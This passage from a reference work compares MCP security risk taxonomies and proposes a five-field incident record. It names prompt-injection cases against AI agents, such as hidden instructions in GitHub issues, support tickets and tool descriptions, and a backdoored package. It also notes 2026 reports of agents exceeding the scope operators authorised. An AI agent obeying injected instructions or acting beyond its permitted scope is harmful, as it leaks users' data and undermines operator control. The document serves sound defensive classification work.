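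Adversarial resilience does not belong here, since hidden instructions come from an attacker and already account for two categories in the security table. The researchers say that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in MCP, and this is true of the consequences, since an injected instruction and an accidental misreading can both cause the same wrong payment. The cause still matters for the fix, because a better login or a signed tool description does not prevent misreadings, although a payment limit helps in both cases.

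The survey's distinction is worth keeping, although its table applies it inconsistently. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper excludes general model safety but lists overreliance on the language model, which it explains as including ordinary errors of judgement.

### Where each scheme puts the seven classes

| Class | Red Hat | OWASP | Coalition for Secure AI | Shen and colleagues | Gaire and colleagues | NSA |
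|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Shares a heading with authorisation | Shares an item with authorisation; token mismanagement | Own category | MCP-01 to MCP-03 | No class; server impersonation counts as supply chain | Access control; token or session security |
| Authorisation | Shares a heading with authentication | Shares an item with authentication; scope creep | Own category | MCP-04 to MCP-06 | No class; confused deputy counts as protocol abuse | Access control |
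| Command execution | Own heading | Own item | Mainly input validation | MCP-07, MCP-37 | An effect of context poisoning | Examples only |
| Prompt injection | Own heading, beside tool injection | Own item, beside tool poisoning | Failure to separate data from control | MCP-10 to MCP-12, MCP-19, MCP-20 | Context poisoning; prompt injection; adversarial resilience | Part of insecure serialisation |
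| Sampling | Own heading | None | A route for prompt injection | None | None | None |
| Logging | Own heading | Own item | Own category | Invisible agent activity | None among the security threats | Own heading |
| Vulnerability management | Own heading | Partly supply chain | Supply chain and lifecycle | Partly supply chain | Partly supply chain | Recommendation only |
| Main gaps | Denial of service, separation of customers | Denial of service, approval fatigue | Most failures without an attacker | Known flaws left unpatched | Authentication, logging | Supply chain |

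OWASP's item MCP01 and Shen and colleagues' category MCP-01 are different things, which is easy to overlook when a report cites only the number.

Only Red Hat gives sampling a class of its own. A server that uses up the accountant's quota would fall under resource exhaustion in the coalition's paper and in MCP-38, and would have no obvious place in OWASP's list. Vulnerability management is missing or scattered because it is something an organisation does, whereas most of the schemes list things that go wrong.

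The schemes borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Florencio Cano, who wrote Red Hat's article, also contributed to the coalition's paper. Gaire and colleagues support their prompt injection category by citing "Florencio (2025)", which appears to be the same article. The NSA cites the coalition, and MCP-38 draws on OWASP. All six schemes include prompt injection in some form, but the case for taking it seriously rests on the experiments, not on this agreement.

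### Why the schemes disagree

The taxonomies put the rug pull, an unapproved change to a tool's definition, in different classes because they have different purposes. Red Hat explains to newcomers what a malicious server can do, so it describes the trick and calls it tool injection. The NSA advises organisations on their procedures, so it treats the change as a poor approval workflow. Shen and colleagues group threats by remedy, and they place the rug pull with identity and supply chain because signed tool definitions would expose the change.

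A code reviewer needs narrower categories to check, for example, whether a function's input can reach a shell. "Command injection" helps with that, as do the CWE numbers that the NSA gives for code execution (CWE-77, 78, 94 and 95). The coalition's category "Trust boundary and privilege design failures" is more useful for discussing a system's design.

Kraishan's census includes only classes that can be detected as a pattern in a tool definition, in source code or in a package's list of dependencies. It can't include approval fatigue, because no file records how carefully a user reads. Kraishan also weighted each class for scoring servers: 5 for a direct path to compromise, 3 for weakened isolation or confidentiality, and 1 for poor housekeeping.

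*MCP-DPT* (2026) sorts attacks by who has to build the defence. Its six layers are the model provider, the host, the client, the server, the network, and the registry or supply chain. The paper claims to be the first taxonomy arranged this way, although MCP-38 had grouped threats by remedy a month earlier. The two groupings can still differ, because one remedy may need work from more than one party. For example, MCP-38's remedy for a rug pull is signed manifests, which require the server's developer to sign and the host to check the signature.

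### Schemes that describe an older protocol

All six schemes in the table describe MCP as it was before July 2026. The coalition covers revisions 2025-06-18 and 2025-11-25, and the NSA cites the latter. Gaire and colleagues describe stateful sessions and write that MCP relies on control over processes where web interfaces use credentials in headers. That stopped being true of remote servers when revision 2025-03-26 added authorisation. Like Shen and colleagues, they name the network transport that the same revision replaced. Red Hat presents sampling as a current feature, and OWASP's ten items are still dated 2025.

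Much of the taxonomies' content is easy to adapt to changes in the protocol. In its category for session hijacking, MCP-38 advises servers to tie each session identifier to a user, which also works for state handles. The deprecation of sampling changes little for taxonomies that have no class for it.

The newer features are a bigger problem because no scheme in the table has a class for phishing through elicitation, for a request that names one tool in its header and another in its body, or for a server's interactive page that imitates the host. An analyst can force each into an existing class, such as identity spoofing for the imitation page, but someone who uses one of these lists as a checklist will get no prompt to look for them.

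## How should a risk taxonomy for tool-calling protocols be structured?

If two employees file the same rug pull under different headings in their firm's incident register, the yearly totals are unreliable, and the person who could fix the host may never hear about it. Security researchers worked on this problem decades before MCP existed, and their tests for a good classification still apply.

### Tests for a classification

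Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, give six tests for a taxonomy, which they credit to Amoroso. They refined their own scheme using incidents reported between 1989 and 1997 to the CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University.

- **Mutually exclusive**: an incident that belongs in one category belongs in no other.
- **Exhaustive**: the categories together cover every possibility.
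- **Unambiguous**: the definitions are precise enough that the person classifying doesn't matter.
- **Repeatable**: classifying the same incident again gives the same result.
- **Accepted**: the categories are intuitive enough that people could come to agree on them.
- **Useful**: the result gives some insight into the field.

A taxonomy can satisfy some of the tests at the expense of others. A scheme with the single category "security problem" is exclusive, exhaustive and perfectly repeatable, but it gives no insight. Howard and Longstaff expect even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short on some tests, because it only approximates reality.

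Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) sorted 50 documented flaws in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*. They wanted categories that covered every flaw without overlapping, but found this often infeasible at the finer levels. One flaw was a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable code) that secretly copies itself into later versions and adds a hidden way past the Unix password check. They classified it as a self-replicating Trojan horse, with a secondary entry under "trapdoor".

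They also argue that no taxonomy is neutral, because each one reflects a theory of its subject and determines which facts people record. A firm that files incidents by attack technique will collect good data on techniques but may have no record of who could have prevented the incidents.

### Seven classes, five kinds of thing

The names of the seven classes refer to different kinds of thing:

| Class | Kind | Question it answers |
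|---|---|---|
| Authentication, authorisation | Control | Which check failed? |
| Command execution | Outcome | What did the attacker achieve? |
| Prompt injection | Attack technique | How did the attacker influence the model? |
| Sampling | Protocol feature | Which part of the protocol carried the attack? |
| Logging, vulnerability management | Operating practice | What should the operator do routinely? |

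The classes will overlap however carefully someone defines them, because a single incident can be classified by several of these questions. The MCP Inspector flaw, for example, is correctly classed as an authentication failure by which check failed and as command execution by what the attacker achieved.

Older schemes had the same problem. Landwehr and colleagues listed viruses among security flaws, and *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats Howard's objection that the flaw is the defect behind a virus, not the virus itself. Prompt injection is similar. The supplier's note in an invoice is the attack, while the defect may be an email tool that accepts any recipient.

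The list also has gaps. For example, it has no class for a user who approves everything out of habit.

The taxonomy's strength is that most of its names are familiar. A company's identity team knows that authentication is its job, and a newcomer can remember seven headings. But the headings cause problems when a firm counts incidents under them.

### When the protocol drops the feature

A risk class named after a protocol feature can become less relevant when that feature is deprecated. For example, Model Context Protocol has deprecated sampling and advises developers of new software not to adopt it, so its use should decline.

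Suppose a firm records 20 cases in 2026 in which servers used sampling to run up its model bill. By 2028 its own servers call a model provider directly, and outside callers run up the bill in another 20 cases. The firm lost money just as often, but its count of sampling cases fell from 20 to zero, which wrongly suggests an improvement. The missing control in all 40 cases is a spending limit, which doesn't fit any of the seven classes.

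The firm can't delete the class while older software still uses the feature. It would have to maintain a class that becomes less relevant each year and explain to new staff why it is there.

The Logging class shares its name with the protocol's deprecated logging feature, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the class is obsolete too.

### Ten cases under the seven classes

The table applies the seven classes to ten cases from earlier sections, some of which are demonstrations or flaws that researchers found before any known attack. The assignments and the recommendation further down are this reference's own judgement. A case gets a label for each weakness the attack needed, but it gets "vulnerability management" only if an operator had not installed an available fix.

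| Case | Labels |
|---|---|
| GitHub issue demonstration | Prompt injection, authorisation |
| WhatsApp demonstration with a malicious server | Prompt injection, authorisation |
| Supabase support ticket demonstration | Prompt injection, authorisation |
| Asana data exposure | Authorisation |
| MCP Inspector flaw | Authentication, command execution |
| `mcp-remote` login flaw | Command execution |
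| Windsurf configuration flaw | Prompt injection, command execution |
| SSRF in Google's database toolbox | None |
| `postmark-mcp` backdoor | None |
| Unit 42's test of spending through sampling | Sampling, prompt injection |

Six of the ten need two labels, two need one, and two fit no class. Google's flaw made a server send requests to the wrong places but ran no commands. The `postmark-mcp` package did what its publisher intended, so there was no fix to install. These cases are well known, which tends to happen when several things go wrong at once, so the 60% that need two labels is not an estimate for incidents in general.

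A longer list doesn't solve this. Shen and colleagues observed that no single entry in the frameworks they reviewed adequately described the GitHub or `mcp-remote` cases. Their own list of 38 categories has the same problem. They cite the `mcp-remote` flaw as evidence for both command injection and sandbox escape, and the GitHub case as evidence for parasitic toolchains, indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration through tool output.

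Some practitioners accept the overlap. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, which is meant for incident response teams, states that one incident may fall into several classes. A team that adds up the totals for each class will therefore count some incidents more than once.

### Measuring whether two analysts agree

Repeatability is the easiest of the six tests to measure. Two analysts classify the same incidents without consulting each other, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects their rate of agreement for luck:

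κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of incidents on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents and must choose one label for each. The numbers are invented for illustration.

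| | B: prompt injection | B: authorisation | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: prompt injection** | 24 | 14 | 2 | 40 |
| **A: authorisation** | 10 | 16 | 4 | 30 |
| **A: other** | 2 | 4 | 24 | 30 |
| **Total** | 36 | 34 | 30 | 100 |

1. They agree on 24 + 16 + 24 = 64 incidents, so *p*ₒ = 0.64.
2. Analyst A chooses "prompt injection" 40% of the time and analyst B 36%, so by luck they would both choose it in 0.40 × 0.36 = 14.4% of cases. The figure is 0.30 × 0.34 = 10.2% for "authorisation" and 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% for "other". Together, *p*ₑ = 0.336.
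3. κ = (0.64 − 0.336) / (1 − 0.336) = 0.46.

Of the 36 disagreements, 24 are between prompt injection and authorisation. These would be cases like the GitHub demonstration, where both labels are correct and the analysts had no rule for choosing. If a written rule had led B to choose A's label in all 24, they would agree on 88 incidents and kappa would rise to about 0.82, though a real rule would settle fewer cases.

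The calculation needs exactly one label per incident, so a firm that allows several has to calculate kappa separately for each class, as a yes-or-no question. Kappa can also look poor when one label dominates. If each analyst marks 90% of incidents "outside attacker" and 10% "malicious publisher", and they agree on 90 of 100, kappa is only 0.44, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. The firm should therefore look at the table as well as kappa.

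### A flat ranked list

A flat list is the easiest structure to teach, and it can work as a classification if all its entries describe the same aspect of a risk. Landwehr and colleagues describe a 1976 project at Lawrence Livermore, RISOS, which also used seven categories, including incomplete parameter checks and inadequate user identification. All seven were types of operating system fault, and the researchers assigned each of the 17 flaws they documented to one of them.

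Howard and Longstaff criticise the long lists of attack terms common in the 1990s because the terms overlap. A virus may contain a logic bomb, which is code that waits for a set event before doing damage, so an analyst could file one program under either term. A complete list would also be too long to use and would not show how its entries relate. A very short list, such as corruption, leakage and denial of service, is easy to use but gives little insight.

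Ranking is also difficult because the order depends on what the compiler counts. Command injection would come first in a list sorted by reported MCP flaws but near the bottom in one sorted by Kraishan's census of source code. A ranked list is still a good way to decide what to read about first, provided its compiler publishes the measure behind the ranking.

### A hierarchy

In a hierarchy, an analyst makes a series of choices, each narrower than the last. Landwehr and colleagues built one that classifies security flaws by how they enter a program. They first ask whether someone introduced the flaw intentionally, and if so, whether that person was malicious. They chose this split because the remedies differ. More code review and testing should reduce accidental flaws, whereas malicious ones may call for more trustworthy programmers and better virus detection.

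The same split is useful for MCP. A code reviewer could reasonably expect to find the missing address check in Google's toolbox, because its developers weren't trying to hide it, but might miss the backdoor in `postmark-mcp`, which its publisher had reason to conceal.

A hierarchy also lets a firm add a new risk, such as "phishing through elicitation," under an existing heading and still compare that heading's total with last year's.

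A hierarchical taxonomy must put one question first. Splitting first by who has to act places the WhatsApp rug pull with faults in the host, far from the `postmark-mcp` backdoor, but splitting first by who caused the harm groups the two incidents, because a malicious publisher was behind both. No order serves the host's developer and the person choosing suppliers equally well.

Lower levels of a taxonomy also work poorly between organisations. Trusted Introducer once had a second level of classes, but now strongly advises teams to use only the main categories when communicating with each other and to treat the rest as examples. It expects the second level to cause confusion between organisations, and doubts that it is worth the extra analysis even for internal use.

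### A record with several fields

A taxonomy structured as a record describes each entry in several separate fields, none of which takes priority. Landwehr and colleagues recorded how and when each flaw entered the system and where it was. Simmons, Ellis and Shiva describe a scheme by Kjaerland with four fields (method, target, source and impact), which she used to compare attacks on companies with attacks on governments.

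Howard and Longstaff's version has five fields. An attacker uses a *tool* to exploit a *vulnerability*, which allows an *action* on a *target* and leads to an *unauthorised result*. The GitHub demonstration of 2025 fits most of this scheme surprisingly well:

| Field | Value for the GitHub demonstration | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Information exchange, which includes tricking people into revealing information | Poor, since the attacker tricked a model |
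| Vulnerability | Configuration (the choices were design, implementation or configuration) | Good |
| Action | Copy | Good |
| Target | Data | Good |
| Unauthorised result | Disclosure of information | Good |

Four of the five fields still work after 27 years. A firm using the scheme could rewrite the list of tools and keep its statistics on results. Unit 42's spending test also fits under the scheme's "theft of resources", but it fits none of the seven classes.

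Records have disadvantages. The five fields allow 8 × 3 × 11 × 7 × 5 = 9,240 combinations, which is too many to teach a newcomer. Howard and Longstaff note that many pairings of action and target are unlikely or impossible. An analyst also has to make five decisions for each incident instead of one.

A record also cannot settle whether something is a flaw. Landwehr and colleagues suggest that letting users install programs is a flaw in an air traffic control system, but that forbidding it on a personal computer would be ridiculously restrictive. The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic over stdio depends on a similar difference, between a user's own laptop and a shared web platform. Howard and Longstaff let a system's owner or administrator decide what is authorised.

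### The ten cases as records

MCP calls for slightly different fields from those of 1998, because several companies usually supply the parts of one system.

- **Entry point**: where the harmful input first reached the host, client or server.
- **Missing control**: the check or limit that would have stopped the harm.
- **Consequence**: what happened, or what researchers showed could happen.
- **Party able to fix it**: the developer of the host or client, the developer of the server, or the operator, meaning the person or firm that set up the connection.
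- **Source of harm**: an outsider, the server's publisher, the agent itself, or an error by someone with no ill intent.

| Case | Entry point | Missing control | Consequence | Party able to fix it | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Tool result | Credential for one repository | Disclosure | Operator | Outsider |
| WhatsApp | Tool description | Pinned definitions | Disclosure | Host developer | Publisher |
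| Supabase | Tool result | Database account limited to tickets | Disclosure | Operator | Outsider |
| Asana | Ordinary tool call | Ownership check on records | Possible disclosure | Server developer | Error |
| MCP Inspector | Web request | Login for callers | Command execution | Client developer | Outsider |
| `mcp-remote` | Login metadata | Safe handling of addresses | Command execution | Client developer | Publisher |
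| Windsurf | Web page | Approval of configuration changes | Command execution | Host developer | Outsider |
| Google's toolbox | Tool argument | Check on destinations | Possible disclosure | Server developer | Outsider |
| `postmark-mcp` | Installed package | Review before installation | Disclosure | Operator | Publisher |
| Unit 42 | Sampling request | Spending limit | Cost | Client developer | Publisher |

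Every case now has one value in each field, including the two that fit none of the seven classes. This is partly because the missing-control column allows only one value. The `postmark-mcp` entry is the weakest, since a reviewer could easily overlook one added line of code.

The records also show that developers of hosts and clients could have fixed five of the ten cases. In the seven-class taxonomy, those five are spread across authentication, authorisation, command execution, prompt injection and sampling, so a company that makes a code editor would have to read all five headings to find the problems it could fix.

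### Harm without an attacker, and other protocols

Howard and Longstaff define an attack as a series of intentional steps, which excludes accidents. Their scheme would record the Asana exposure only if someone had exploited it. This definition is too narrow for AI agents because, as Red Hat points out, a model may decide on an action its user never intended, with no malice involved.

Gaire and colleagues show how the cause and the consequence of a risk can vary independently. Their table lists attacks and unintended failures for each of the three traditional goals of computer security (integrity, confidentiality and availability). Under availability, the user loses the service whether an attacker floods a server with requests or an agent gets stuck in a loop of tool calls.

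Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) name three kinds of adversary in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*: people who plant instructions in legitimate data, people who distribute compromised servers, and agents that become adversaries unintentionally. The third kind supports giving the agent its own value in the field for the source of harm, although "adversary" is a poor term for an agent that makes a mistake such as misreading a date.

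In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which agents exceeded the scope their operators had authorised. A record can describe such a case by naming the agent as the source and the limit that failed to restrict it as the missing control.

A double payment caused by a misread due date fits none of the seven classes, but the firm can still record it:

```json
{
  "entry_point": "user request",
  "missing_control": "check for duplicate payments",
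  "consequence": "wrong payment",
  "party_able_to_fix": "server developer",
  "source_of_harm": "agent",
  "protocol_revision": "2026-07-28",
  "also_missing": ["approval for payments"]
}
```

If a supplier's hidden instruction had caused the payment, only the entry point and the source would change.

The five fields should also apply to Agent2Agent, the protocol that connects agents to one another, because they are general. Agent2Agent would add new entry points, such as a message from another company's agent. A class for MCP sampling, by contrast, would have no meaning there. Testing whether the fields carry over would require a set of Agent2Agent incidents.

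### A recommended structure

A firm that has to count, compare and assign incidents should keep a record with the five fields and use the missing control as the main one. That field is the best choice for headline totals because it points to something a person can build or change. The assignment rule has six steps:

1. List the events in the order they happened.
2. As the missing control, choose the earliest one that would have stopped the harm whatever the model did, and would still have let the user finish the task. Put any others under `also_missing`.
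3. As the party able to fix it, name whoever would have to build that control or switch it on.
4. As the consequence, take the worst result that the evidence shows, and mark it "possible" if nobody has demonstrated it.
5. As the source, name whoever set the harm in motion, and don't assume bad intent.
6. Write "unknown" where the evidence does not settle a field.

The Supabase record lists a narrower database account rather than a test database because of the condition in step 2 about the user's task. A test database would not have held the tickets the developer asked for.

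The seven classes become values in different fields. Authentication, authorisation, adequate logs and timely updates are still classed as missing controls, while command execution is now classed as a consequence. Prompt injection is an entry point where the model reads text from outside. Sampling is another entry point, which will fall out of use as old software disappears. Red Hat's headings remain a better introduction for newcomers than a table of fields.

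The drawbacks are considerable. Every incident takes longer to file, and the firm has to relabel old entries or accept a break in its statistics. Step 2 also requires judging what would have happened if a control had existed, and two careful people can disagree about that. Because the rule favors early controls, a manager who looks only at the totals could neglect a later safeguard that would have limited several attacks at once.

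Published accounts often lack the detail needed to identify the missing control. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions a flaw in AI Engine, a WordPress plugin, that exposed more than 100,000 sites to privilege escalation through MCP until it was patched in June 2025. An analyst with only that summary can record the consequence but must write "unknown" for the missing control. If many records are like this, the missing control, which is the taxonomy's main field, will be the field most often left unknown.

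No one has tested these five fields on a large set of MCP incidents. Before adopting them, a firm could have two analysts classify the same 50 past incidents separately and calculate kappa for each field. Where kappa is low, the firm should rewrite the definitions or merge values that the analysts keep confusing. If they still can't agree on the missing control, the firm should count incidents by a field they do agree on, perhaps the consequence, though it won't be able to tell from those counts what to fix.
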